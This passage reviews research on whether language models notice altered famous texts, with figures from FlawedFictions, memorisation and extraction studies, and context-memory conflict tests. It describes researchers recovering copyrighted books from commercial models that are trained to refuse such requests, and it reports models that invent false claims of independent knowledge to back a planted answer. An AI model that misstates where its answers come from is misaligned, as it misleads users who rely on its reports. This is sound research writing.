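About 70% of the stories passed the last step. The benchmark, FlawedFictions, has 207 of them and 207 unaltered ones. Most are old fairy tales, myths and legends, and the average length is 731 words.

It has two scores. *Accuracy* is the share of stories for which the model correctly says whether there is an error. The *combined score* also requires a model that reports an error to quote the sentences that contain it and the sentences they contradict. At least one sentence in each set must be right. Answering "no error" to every story therefore earns 50% on both scores. The students in the table were nine English undergraduates, who read 50 of the stories.

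| | Accuracy | Combined score | Flawed stories reported as flawed | Flawed stories with the right sentences quoted | Correct reports that quoted the wrong sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 67% | 83% | 64% | 23% |
| Students | 76% | 68% | 64% | 48% | 25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 73% | 66% | 87% | 72% | 17% |
| o1, low reasoning effort | 71% | 65% | 44% | 34% | 23% |
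| GPT-4o, asked to think step by step | 64% | 58% | 45% | 33% | 27% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57% | 38% | 73% | 34% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 10% | 99% | 18% | 82% |

The last column is derived from the two before it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the students on accuracy, but the published precision and recall imply that it reported errors in about 31% of the intact stories, compared with about 12% for the students. The students missed more of the real errors. Llama 3.1 8B reported errors in nearly every story.

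Longer stories were much harder. On a second set, with stories of up to 4,000 words, o1 had the best combined score at 53%, but a model that always answered "no error" would have scored 51%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning reported errors in 90% of the flawed stories and, by the same calculation, in about 88% of the intact ones, so its high detection rate is very little evidence that it could tell them apart.

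### Right that there is an error, wrong about what it is

The last column of the table is probably the closest published figure to a false-commentary rate for altered fiction. When the strongest models correctly said that a story had an error, they quoted the wrong sentences about a sixth to a quarter of the time. This isn't as bad as inventing an edition, but an answer that locates the error wrongly usually explains it wrongly too. Ahuja and colleagues give examples that show how this happens.

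One altered story is a Norwegian folk tale in which trolls descend on a cottage every Christmas Eve to eat the family's food. The family lays the table as usual, but in the altered version the trolls "looked around puzzled, not finding their usual feast". Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed this and instead objected that Halvor, the owner of the cottage, later tells a troll that a traveller's white bear is his cat and is still under his stove. Halvor is bluffing to scare the trolls away, which is the point of the story. In an altered ghost story by Ambrose Bierce, the planted line says that a notoriously private old man shared personal stories with his neighbours. The model instead objected to footprints in the snow that are consistent with the plot.

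Both answers passed a check in which another instance of the model reviewed each proposed error. Both also count as correct on the yes-or-no question. Ahuja and colleagues asked for quoted sentences because free-text explanations are hard to grade, so they did not measure how often the explanations were false.

The models also explained errors that weren't there. In an unaltered version of "Sleeping Beauty", a countryman tells the prince that about fifty years ago his father told him about the princess, who must sleep for a hundred years. This is possible because the father had heard it from the grandfather, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet called it impossible. However, human checkers agreed with 8 of the 37 complaints about unaltered stories that they reviewed from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the researchers dropped those stories from the final scores.

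These are false readings of a plot, and none of them involves the history of a text. A model can find a continuity error without remembering the original, by comparing the beginning with the end. Ahuja and colleagues worried that a model might judge the unaltered tales to be free of errors only because it recognised them. They argue that this was uncommon because the models raised so many false alarms. They also replaced the originals with completely rewritten stories, which no model could have memorised, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about the same. FlawedFictions therefore provides little evidence about whether models can use their memory of a famous text to find a change.

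### Biblical phrases in imitation McCarthy

The best results come from the small test, published in April 2026, in which Cameron checked whether models were just repeating McCarthy's critics. He gave thirteen short passages to Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. McCarthy wrote six of them, and another language model wrote the remaining seven in his style minutes before the test, with phrases from the King James Bible in four and no echoes in the other three.

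The prompt asked for any "literary or biblical allusions" without naming McCarthy or the King James version. It also told the models to answer "uncertain" or "no allusion" rather than make something up.

| Passages | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real, echo known to critics (3) | 9 | 5 named the source, 2 hedged, 2 missed it |
| Real, no critic found who mentions the echo (3) | 9 | 7 named the source, 1 hedged, 1 missed it |
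| Imitation with a planted echo (4) | 12 | 12 named the source |
| Imitation without an echo (3) | 9 | 8 reported none, 1 hedged false alarm |

The planted echoes were altered as well as moved. In Matthew 10, Jesus tells his followers that no sparrow falls without God's knowledge and that the hairs of their heads are all numbered. One imitation gives the numbered hairs to the sparrows. GPT-5 pointed out the transfer from people to birds, and Claude described the passage as an "ironic inversion" of the Bible's reassurance. Both models named the right source and correctly described what had changed, so models can evidently detect a change in a familiar text without inventing false commentary about it.

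The evidence is thin, however. Both remarks concern the same passage, and Cameron scored only whether a model named the intended source, so nobody checked the rest of the twelve answers for invented commentary. All four planted echoes come from well-known verses, such as "nothing new under the sun". Each model normally received each passage once. Cameron didn't run the test without the instruction to prefer "uncertain", so the instruction's effect is unknown, but it probably prevented some guesses. The single false alarm, from GPT-5, was a possible echo of Ecclesiastes that the model labelled uncertain.

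Caution also led Claude, the most hesitant of the three, to stop short of a correct answer. It named Jeremiah 31:33 as a possible source for a dream about horses in *All the Pretty Horses* but declined to claim an allusion.

The clocks in *The Road* stop at 1:17, a time critics often connect with Revelation 1:17. Gemini hedged on the time and the other two models missed it. Cameron regards this as his best evidence that the models weren't reciting criticism. It is only one item, but the perfect score on passages that had existed for only minutes supports the same conclusion.

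Unlike the change in the Austen example, every phrase planted in the probe had a real source, which the models had almost certainly learned. A model asked where the numbered hairs came from can recall Matthew, but it has no source to recall for "lease". Cameron's result shows that models can comment accurately on a change when they know the answer, but it doesn't show what they would say when they don't know it.

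### Substitution, insertion and deletion

The kind of change affects both how hard it is to find and which parts of an answer a test can score.

| Test | Change | Original on the page | Parts scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| AbsenceBench | Deleted lines | Yes | Localisation and restoration |
| FlawedFictions | Altered facts | No | Detection and localisation |
| Cameron's probe | Reworked phrases in new prose | No | Detection, and the source as one item of commentary |

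An inserted passage is usually the easiest change to find, because the added words are visible in the text and may clash with their surroundings. The iPhone inserted into *The Great Gatsby* did not test memory. To do that, an insertion would have to match the author's style and contradict nothing in the plot.

Deleted words have no surprisal figures of their own, so a deletion can only affect the figures for the words after the gap. If the sentences on either side join smoothly, there may be hardly any effect. The deletion in *The Waves* is unusually easy to detect because it broke the grammar.

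Newer work suggests that omissions are still a weak point. For *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), researchers had models review lists of acceptable answers after adding a wrong item or removing a right one. Small models caught the added items six to seven times as often as the missing ones. A leading model looked far more balanced, with a ratio of about 1.5. But it also proposed additions to lists that had nothing missing, so the researchers subtracted those false alarms:

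d(omission) = D(omission) − F(addition)

D is how often the reviewer restores a missing item, and F is how often it proposes the same addition to an intact list. The leading model's result was indistinguishable from zero on one collection of lists and below zero on the other, where it added wrong items more often than it restored missing ones.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports the same weakness in models that check clinical notes. A panel reviewed the faults that models had reported and upheld 32.2% of the wrong doses but only 6.1% of the omissions. It helped to have the model first list the facts that should be in the note and then look for each one. A model that knew a poem well enough could try the same method from memory.

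Substitution suits the Austen kind of test best. The altered word has a known position and a known original, so a grader can mark detection, localisation and restoration separately. However, a substitution can produce wording that is itself genuine, as has happened in tests of software that checks recitations of the Qur'an. Elnawasany (2026), in *A Corpus-Aligned Uthmani-to-Standard Quranic Word Mapping and a Deterministic Recitation Validator*, tested a checker on 124 cases, half of them made by a script that substitutes, deletes and inserts words or varies the vowel marks. The checker, which contains the full text and no language model, got 122 right. *Muslim* (2026), which describes a voice assistant built around the checker, reports that in both failures, changing a single word had turned one verse into an exact copy of another. Similarly, a "wrong" word in a literary test might appear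 in a real edition, and a model that cited that edition would be correct.

### With and without the original on the page

When the original is provided, finding the change only requires comparing the two texts, and ordinary software does this better than the models in AbsenceBench did. But software can't determine whether a difference matters. *What Counts as a Mistake?* (2026), which is about another recitation app, notes that a human listener would never mention many of the differences between a recitation and the text, such as a phrase repeated after a breath or a slip that the reciter corrects at once. Comparisons of novels have the same problem, since spelling and punctuation change between editions.

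Supplying a source text doesn't guarantee good commentary either, because it may be the wrong text. The automatic search in Cameron's system sometimes paired a McCarthy passage with the wrong part of the Bible, and in two of those cases the model still reported a moderate connection.

Without the original, a model has to rely on the logic of the passage or on memory. Memory can expose a defect. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), researchers gave a model part of a book and examined the continuations it was likely to produce. In one case, their copy of the book had a typo. The model gave no measurable probability to the exact text in that copy but 86% to versions within a few edits of it, and the closest of these corrected the typo. The researchers didn't ask the model whether anything was wrong, so this shows only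 that it had the correct wording in memory.

*Visual Sanad* (2026) tested models on a familiar text, but it altered the citations rather than the words. Each model saw an image of a Qur'an quotation in English with a chapter and verse number, and had to judge from memory whether the two matched. The mismatched examples paired a genuine verse with the wrong number. Models could abstain, an option that most tests of this kind lack. The design tests whether a model will accept someone else's false attribution, rather than whether it will make one up.

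No published test from 2026 appears to alter the wording of well-known books and ask models to find the edit from memory. The test with invented Harry Potter spells that AI Fire reported came closest, but the testers asked for a list of spells, not whether the books had been changed. They also used all seven novels, more than a million words. The newsletter offers two explanations for the failure: the models recited spells they already knew, and they lost track of details in the middle of a long text. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Asking about one short chapter containing the invented spell "Fumbus" would have helped.

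## What models retain of famous books

Without a direct test of whether models can find an altered word from memory, the best evidence is research on how much of famous novels they can reproduce. Most of this research concerns copyright, so researchers tested whether a model could produce long passages word for word. Noticing one changed word requires much less recall, so a model may be able to do it even with a book it couldn't recite.

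### Why noticing is easier than reciting

Suppose a model knows a passage of 50 tokens well, and gives each correct token a probability of 0.95 when the correct tokens come before it. The probability of reciting the whole passage is the product of the 50 figures:

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08

The model would succeed about once in 13 attempts, so someone who asked for the passage a few times might conclude that the model had never learned it.

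Now suppose someone changes one word, and the model gives the new word a probability of 0.001. With natural logarithms, surprisal comes out in *nats* (one nat is about 1.44 bits):

original token: −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.05 nats

altered token: −ln 0.001 ≈ 6.9 nats

The altered word's surprisal is about 135 times that of its neighbours. It is also higher than the total for the whole unaltered passage, which is about 2.6 nats.

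Pasted text also keeps the model from drifting away from the book. When a model recites a book, each token it produces becomes part of the context for the next, so a single wrong token can lead it away from the text permanently. When the user supplies the passage, the model receives the next word regardless of what it would have predicted. An altered word may make the few words after it less predictable, but the rest of the passage soon identifies the place again.

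The predictions that make an altered word stand out often also make the original word likely. "Lease" looks wrong in Austen's sentence largely because the model assigns a high probability to "wife", based only on the text before the altered spot. In the worked example, the model would have a 95% chance of continuing with the right word, but only an 8% chance of reproducing the whole passage. Models should therefore often be able to restore short alterations, provided they can use these predictions when answering a question. Whether they can report their own surprisal is a separate matter.

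An unlikely word is a better sign of a change when the model assigns a high probability to a different word. High surprisal alone doesn't prove that anyone has changed the text. In a novel outside the model's training data, the author's own unusual word might have a probability of 0.001, with no other word above 0.05.

A deletion leaves a weaker trace because it can show only in the words after the gap. If the next sentence begins with "He" or "The", that word might have a probability of 0.05 even where the model expected something else, which is a surprisal of only 3 nats. Restoring a deletion is also harder, because the model has to reproduce several tokens in a row. If it gets each token right with probability 0.95, it reproduces a missing line of ten tokens with probability of about 0.60.

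These figures would be the same whether a printer, an editor or the user had put "lease" in the sentence, so they don't show who made the change. A model has to learn facts about a novel's editions or critics separately.

### Filling in a missing name

In *Speak, Memory*, an early study of remembered fiction, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on a task close to one-word restoration. They collected 571 works of fiction published between 1749 and 2020 and took 100 passages of 40 to 60 tokens from each. Every passage contained one character's name and no other names. They replaced the name with a blank and asked the models to fill it in, which they call a *name cloze*. GPT-4 correctly answered "Okonkwo" for a passage from Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart* that describes a man and his family going out to plant yams after heavy rain.

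One of the researchers tried the task without looking anything up and got no names right. Answering "Mary" every time would have scored 0.6%.

| Books | GPT-4's correct names |
|---|---|
| *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* | 98% |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 76% |
| *Pride and Prejudice* | 62% |
| *1984* | 57% |
| All novels from before 1923 | 24.4% |
| Science fiction and fantasy | 23.5% |
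| Bestsellers | 3.3% |
| Pulitzer Prize nominees | 2.6% |
| English-language fiction from outside the US and UK | 2.0% |
| Novels by Black authors | 1.7% |

Both models are long out of date, but later studies found the same unevenness. Models seem to remember a book better when it appears more often on the web. Ten-word strings from *Alice* returned an average of 2,590 Google results, compared with 279 for *Anne of Green Gables*. The rank correlation between GPT-4's score and the number of Google results was 0.74 for books from before 1928 and 0.37 for later books. Chang and colleagues think a book's general popularity explains both its presence on the web and the model's memory of it.

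A correct name doesn't always show that the model remembers the passage. In *Remember to Forget*, Zhang, Seminck and Amsili (2024) repeated the test with freely available models and added 575 French books. Most books scored close to zero, with a few outliers. They noticed that some passages revealed the book through words such as "Muggles" or through Hagrid's way of speaking. A model could recognise the book and name its main character, who was the right answer in 29% of the English passages. This may partly explain the record score for *Alice*, since "Alice" must be the missing name in many of its passages.

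*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) lists the name-cloze study among those that overstate memorisation by relying on very short pieces of text. In the paper's own test on Wikipedia, the open model OLMo 2 32B correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.54% of passages from its training data and 1.84% of passages written after its training. About a quarter of its correct answers on the training passages could therefore be ordinary prediction rather than memory.

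This objection matters less for restoring an altered word, because a correct guess repairs the text as well as a memory does. But guessing from the general setting can produce a plausible wrong name. In passages from J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Silmarillion*, the missing name was "Melkor" eight times, and ChatGPT never gave it. It wrongly answered "Aragorn" four times. Aragorn is a hero of *The Lord of the Rings*, so the model had apparently recognised Tolkien's world but not the passage. Chang and colleagues found a similar pattern across many books, with GPT-4's wrong names more likely to come from a book it knew well than from one it barely knew.

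The models had instructions to guess even if uncertain, so the study can't show how often they would otherwise have said they didn't know.

### How much of a book a model holds

A more thorough method measures probabilities through an entire book. It requires an *open-weight* model, one whose parameters anyone can download, because most commercial services don't reveal the probability of every token. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 such models on 200 of the nearly 200,000 books in Books3, a pirated collection.

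The researchers moved through each book in steps of ten characters. At each step they gave the model 50 tokens of the real text and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a continuation as memorised if this probability was at least 0.1%. Because the probabilities of the 50 tokens are multiplied together, reaching that threshold requires an average (geometric mean) of about 87% per token. They then calculated *coverage*, the share of the book's characters that fell inside at least one memorised continuation.

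The researchers checked the threshold by running the same procedure on books published in 2025, after the models' training. Only copyright notices and popular quotations passed.

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B retained more than any other model tested. The training data for the Llama models included Books3, a dataset of books, yet the amount retained varied enormously from book to book.

| Book | Coverage by Llama 3.1 70B |
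|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* (J. K. Rowling) | 96.3% |
| *The Alchemist* (Paulo Coelho) | 49.1% |
| *Beloved* (Toni Morrison) | 12.5% |
| *Sandman Slim* (Richard Kadrey) | under 0.4% |

An average would not show this, because the model had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3. Other models of about the same size memorised much less of the same books. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B.

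Models also memorized some parts of a book better than others. The seven largest models had all memorized the same two parts of *Beloved*, which contain famous quotations that appear on many websites. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of Ta-Nehisi Coates's essay collection *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but with long gaps. A test that alters a famous line may therefore be weak evidence of how well a model has memorized the rest of the book.

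Coverage of *Beloved* rose from 12.5% to nearly 80% with 800 tokens of real text before each continuation instead of 50. The same alteration might be much easier to detect at the end of a pasted chapter than in a single sentence, although the study did not test alterations.

#### From recital to single words

These results probably understate how well the models could restore one word. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* includes a calculation that shows why. If a token isn't the model's first choice, its probability can't be more than one half, because the first choice has at least as much. Ten such tokens would bring the probability of the passage below the threshold, even if the model were certain of the other 40:

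0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098 < 0.001

Any continuation that passes can therefore have at most nine of these tokens. In the other 41 or more of the 50 positions, the book's token is the model's first choice. A model might recite the passage only once in a thousand attempts and still rank the correct token first in at least 82% of positions.

Memory weaker than this can still be detected from a model's probabilities. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* replaces the fixed threshold with a comparison between a book from the training data and a similar text that the model can't have seen. For Llama 3.1 70B, the resulting thresholds ranged from 10⁻²¹ down to 10⁻²⁷ for 50 tokens. No realistic number of attempts would produce a passage with a probability of 10⁻²⁷, but that probability is equivalent to an average of about 29% per token, which is higher than the model would reach through general skill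 at predicting English prose.

At that level, the original word will often not be the model's first choice. The model might retain enough of the book to detect an altered word, but too little to supply the original. This is probably when a model would correctly detect a change and then invent the original wording, though these studies didn't ask the models to comment on anything.

### Books recited by commercial systems

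Companies usually train their chat systems not to reproduce copyrighted books, so a model that refuses to recite a book can look as if it hasn't memorized it. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short piece of a book's opening, then repeatedly asked it to continue.

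They measured *near-verbatim recall*, which compares the output with the book word by word:

recall = words in long matching blocks / words in the book

The method joins matching stretches separated by small differences, then discards any block shorter than 100 words. The blocks must also come in the same order as in the book. This avoids counting stock phrases and chance matches, but it misses some genuine recall. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

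| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest block |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

These figures are better read as the minimum each model retained than as a ranking, because the settings differed and GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced at least 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. It could probably have attempted the harder version of Anthropic's 2023 test, which would change only bonds to stocks in *Gatsby*. But for most of the copyrighted books, the runs usually recovered 10% or less. Grok 3 recovered 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, which came to about 3,700 words. None of the models continued the opening of Courtney Milan's *The Duchess War* closely enough for the researchers to go further.

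### Knowing the story without the wording

Ahmed and colleagues found that when the models stopped reproducing a book, the text they wrote instead frequently reused its characters, themes and events. GPT-4.1 produced no countable passage of *A Game of Thrones*, but it wrote a version of the scene in which Ser Waymar Royce meets the Others. It gave one of them armour "pale as bone", where George R. R. Martin's text describes one as "hard as old bones, with flesh pale as milk".

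Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the first paragraph of *Sandman Slim* and let it continue. They couldn't identify any copied text in the result, but it introduced the hero as James Stark and mentioned Mason Faim, another character from the book, though neither name was in the prompt.

A small test on Herman Melville's novel shows that a model can begin reciting a passage correctly and then start inventing. For *Reconstructing Moby-Dick with large language models*, a blogger gave four OpenAI models three paragraphs at a time and asked for the next. GPT-4o came close to the real text in 49% of 59 attempts, while the three smaller models never did. In one attempt, GPT-4o correctly reproduced a sentence and a half about Captain Ahab's irritation at the sight of two officers from another ship. It then had the officers "amicably exchanging hails" with Ahab's mates. In the novel, they swing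 a pair of ropes towards Ahab, forgetting that a man with one leg can't easily climb aboard. The invented part fits the scene, and a reader who recognised the opening might well trust it.

All of these models had to produce a continuation, so they invented one partly because the request called for it. Giving a false history of an edition without being asked is different. Still, the examples show that a model can retain a book's names and events without retaining its wording, which gives it plenty of accurate details to use in a false comment.

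### When "the original" is several texts

Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few letters of the first Harry Potter novel, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and had it keep generating from its own output. They supplied nothing else, apart from chapter headings that the software sometimes added. The model produced almost the entire book, with a word-level similarity of 0.992 to the copy in Books3.

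In the first chapter, Hagrid has arrived on a flying motorcycle and is about to leave. In the Books3 copy, he says he had "best get this bike away". The model instead had him say he would be "takin' Sirius his bike back". It did this every time, whatever generation settings the researchers used.

The researchers first took the model's line for a hallucination, but the change was so specific that they looked into it. The line was in editions printed before 2004. The publisher replaced it because it didn't fit the later books' account of Sirius Black. The model had recalled a real version of the novel, and the researchers were comparing its output with a different one.

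Smaller differences, mostly in formatting or spelling, were much more common. According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), the Books3 copy has British spelling, but the model generated the American version. Such a model could treat "Mum" in a British reader's copy as an alteration of "Mom".

Punctuation can have the same effect. Researchers who tested Llama 2 70B on *The Great Gatsby* found 1,606 passages that failed the memorisation test when the wording had to match their copy exactly, but passed when they allowed up to five token edits. A typical difference was a space after a dash. The researchers suggest that the model may have trained on several editions. A spike in surprisal at such a spot would come from a difference in typesetting rather than from someone tampering with the text.

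One reference copy therefore isn't always enough to mark an answer about an altered text. Suppose a reader pastes Hagrid's line from a recent edition and asks whether anything is wrong with it. A model might reply that someone has changed the line and that it originally mentioned Sirius. A grader with only the recent edition would record a false alarm and an invented reading, but both of the model's statements would be true. The same grader might be equally suspicious, this time correctly, of the claim that "lease" came from a Dublin printing.

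In the experiment, Llama reproduced the older sentence, but its output didn't indicate that a newer one existed, or when or why the publisher made the change. Cooper and colleagues cite a separate source on the revision for the date and the reason.

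## What models say when a text contradicts what they remember

When a model reads an altered version of a famous text, the wording it is given conflicts with the wording it learned in training. Researchers call this a *context–memory conflict*. The model can follow the altered text, follow its memory, or report the conflict. It can also report the conflict and then invent a story in which both versions are genuine.

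Suppose a user changes the opening of Charles Dickens's *A Christmas Carol* (1843) from "Marley was dead" to "Marley was deaf", and asks what the first sentence tells us about Marley. These made-up answers show the four responses:

| Response | Answer |
|---|---|
| Follow the page | Marley is deaf, a sign that he never listened to the poor. |
| Follow memory | Marley is dead. |
| Report the conflict | This copy has "deaf" where I remember "dead", and I don't know why. |
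| Report it and invent a reconciliation | Dickens wrote "dead" but changed it to "deaf" for his public readings. |

The last answer is believable because Dickens did read the story in public, but the user made the change. "Marley is dead" leaves out that the text on the page is different, though it is true of the book. An explanation that reconciles the two versions can also be correct. Cooper and colleagues first took the line about Sirius's bike for a hallucination, but it came from an older edition.

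### Whether the page or memory wins

Early work found that models relied on memory even when a question was purely about logic. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) gave three models pairs of statements and asked whether the second followed from the first. In one test they changed the first statement at random, so that the second almost never followed. For example, "George Bush resided in Texas" doesn't imply that he is a politician from Texas. When the models already took the second statement to be true, they were 1.9 to 2.2 times as likely to answer wrongly that it followed.

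The researchers concluded that names work as "indices" to memorised statements. When they replaced the people, places and things in the statements with other common ones, leaving the logic intact, the share of valid inferences that GPT-3.5 recognised fell from 92.3% to 55.3%. Telling the models to ignore their memory made little difference. If names do work this way, leaving Scrooge's name in an altered passage would make a model more likely to answer from the memorised book. *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (2024) describes a similar result for short narratives, where a model generally identified the right cause only if the story agreed with what it had learned in training.

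Later studies found a subtler effect. In *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026), familiar material helped models reason, but they seldom just recited what they had memorised. The study replaced the names, dates and numbers in the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects with fictitious ones, then asked nine models the same kinds of question about both versions. All nine did worse on the fictitious version when a question required reasoning and its answer depended on the replaced details. But only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to those questions repeated the real-world fact.

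Those percentages come from documents with every name replaced, which removes the cues that McKenna and colleagues thought important. A novel with one altered word keeps nearly all of those cues. Tighidet and colleagues replaced only some of the details. As they replaced more, accuracy fell until about half were fictitious, then partly recovered, which they attribute to conflict over the names that were still familiar. Even from this test, we can learn little about a single edit, because most questions about a document wouldn't involve the altered detail and average accuracy would hardly change.

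Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, found almost no conflict. They had nine models turn short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences. Swapping in false facts lowered the models' faithfulness to the list by only 0.05 points on a scale from 1 to 5, as scored by an AI judge. With another judge, which agreed less well with human raters, the drop was 0.18. Some of the conflict reported in earlier studies may therefore have come from the grading.

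The largest models were almost as faithful to lists they had classed as false (4.92) as to those they had classed as true (4.94). This is evidence against the objection that the models were faithful only because many of the facts were too obscure for them to remember. Many of the facts may still have been obscure, since the best model could tell true, false and fictional lists apart only 54% of the time, when guessing would have scored about 33%.

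Llama 4 Scout provided two exceptions. The list dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, and the model followed its memory and changed the date to the correct year, 1620. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, pointing out that he hadn't been born yet.

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, offer a reason why the results differ so much. They first identified facts that a model consistently held to be true, then gave it passages that contradicted them. The contradictions hardly mattered when the model only had to copy a sentence from the passage, which is close to what Kochelka and colleagues asked for. They mattered far more when it had to answer a question:

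- Told to use only the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage made an implausible claim that contradicted its memory than when the two agreed.
- Told to use only its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with it, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible.

The same model thus relied on memory when it should have used the text, and also did the reverse. The researchers illustrate plausibility with explanations for the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. Mars's gravity is a plausible cause, and a dance party is not. By that standard, the word "deaf" should mislead a model more than an iPhone in *The Great Gatsby* would.

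Some of the tasks required the model to report both answers and explain the contradiction, which is how a model should respond to an altered novel. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7% when it received one passage that agreed with its memory and another that plausibly contradicted it. The models had to write an explanation before picking from four options, but Sun and colleagues graded only the choice, so a model could have invented a history for the disagreement and still received full marks.

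### Rewritten riddles, fables and mysteries

The closest experiment to altering a famous text uses riddles. In a well-known one, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, spends three days there and also leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in this and 29 other riddles to remove the trick. In their version, the cowboy leaves on Monday. They asked nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for an answer and a one-sentence explanation, and also tested 100 adults.

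| | Correct on originals | Correct on altered versions |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Adults | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The nine models used a trick or a non-literal reading in 49.7% of their answers to the altered riddles. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually avoided this, but every other model did it more than a third of the time. None of the models used extended reasoning in this test, so they might do better with it.

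To test how well each model remembered the riddles, the researchers gave it the first 40% of each original and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version.

This does not rule out the idea that a well-remembered sentence makes an altered word stand out. A model could register "Monday" as unexpected and still give the stock solution, and nobody asked the models whether the riddles had been changed. Saying that the cowboy's horse is called Friday is a false remark about the altered text, but without any sign that the model noticed the alteration, it counts as a missed change, not false commentary.

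*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) describes the same pattern in 11 models, using 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. The best models were nearly perfect on the originals but did much worse on the variants, mostly because they repeated the stock solution. In *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), models generally did better on an altered problem when the prompt included the original and its solution. However, examples of other altered problems helped too, so both kinds of prompt may simply have signaled that the problem had a catch.

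Experiments with rewritten stories are less informative. *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) collected 709 fables and short stories and asked models to choose the moral of each from five options. In one altered version, the mountain that goes into labour and gives birth to a mouse becomes a volcano that gives birth to a rat. Swapping characters lowered GPT-4o's accuracy only from 84.0% to 82.2%. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the researchers also added misleading adjectives and empty statements such as "A fact is a fact". The moral is the same in both versions, so a model could choose it correctly by reading the new version or by remembering the old one.

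A detective story works better, because changing the names changes the answer. The culprit in Conan Doyle's "Silver Blaze" is John Straker. If all the characters were renamed and a model still named Straker, it would be answering from memory. In *WHODUNIT*, Gupta (2025) ran this kind of test on classic mysteries with three models from the GPT-4 family. Accuracy fell noticeably when he swapped all the characters' names, but he gives the size of the drop only in a chart. He reports lower accuracy with famous replacement names in the abstract, but an increase with names from Harry Potter, Hollywood and Bollywood in the results section. He also counts all wrong answers alike, so the paper doesn't show how often a model named the original culprit.

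### Invented support for a planted answer

None of these experiments counted false explanations. Jeripity Venkata tried to in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (May 2026). He took 200 factual questions, half about subjects with very popular Wikipedia pages and half about obscure ones, and wrote a plausible wrong answer for each. For a question about who directed the film *Supercock*, the right answer is Gus Trikonis and the planted one is David Nutter, another real director.

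There were four conditions, and each question went through three of them:

1. For famous subjects, the model's own earlier answer appears in the conversation, and the user then reports a source that contradicts it.
2. For obscure subjects, the user does the same.
3. The model must answer only from a document containing the planted answer.
4. The model must answer from its own knowledge, with a warning that the document may contain errors.

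In every condition, the model reasoned step by step, rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and then answered. Software searched the replies that accepted the planted answer for ones that used a phrase such as "I know" or "from my training" near that answer and did not credit the document. The study covers eight models, counting Gemini and Claude with and without extended reasoning as separate models.

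| Model | Replies accepting the planted answer | Share flagged as claiming independent knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 363 | 15.2% |
| GPT-4o | 260 | 6.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 286 | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 259 | 5.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 284 | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 298 | 4.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 262 | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 251 | 3.6% |

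These shares are too high, because a manual check found that about 40% of the flagged replies were false positives. In most of those, the model used such phrases while weighing up the planted answer. Correcting for this lowers Llama's share to about 9%, and the others' to between 2% and 4% if the same error rate applies to them.

The shares may also understate what happens in a real conflict. When told to use only the document, the models accepted the planted answer about 98% of the time, and these replies make up roughly 1,560 of the 2,263 in the table. A model following that instruction has little reason to claim knowledge of its own. If all of Llama's flagged replies came from the other conditions, its share there would be about a third before the correction and a fifth after it.

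Two of Llama's replies are examples of this invention. When asked about The Hague, with Douglas County as the planted answer, Llama wrote that "there is indeed a The Hague, a village in Nebraska", but no such village exists. When the planted answer described something called "Load" as a platform game, Llama said there was a video game of that name.

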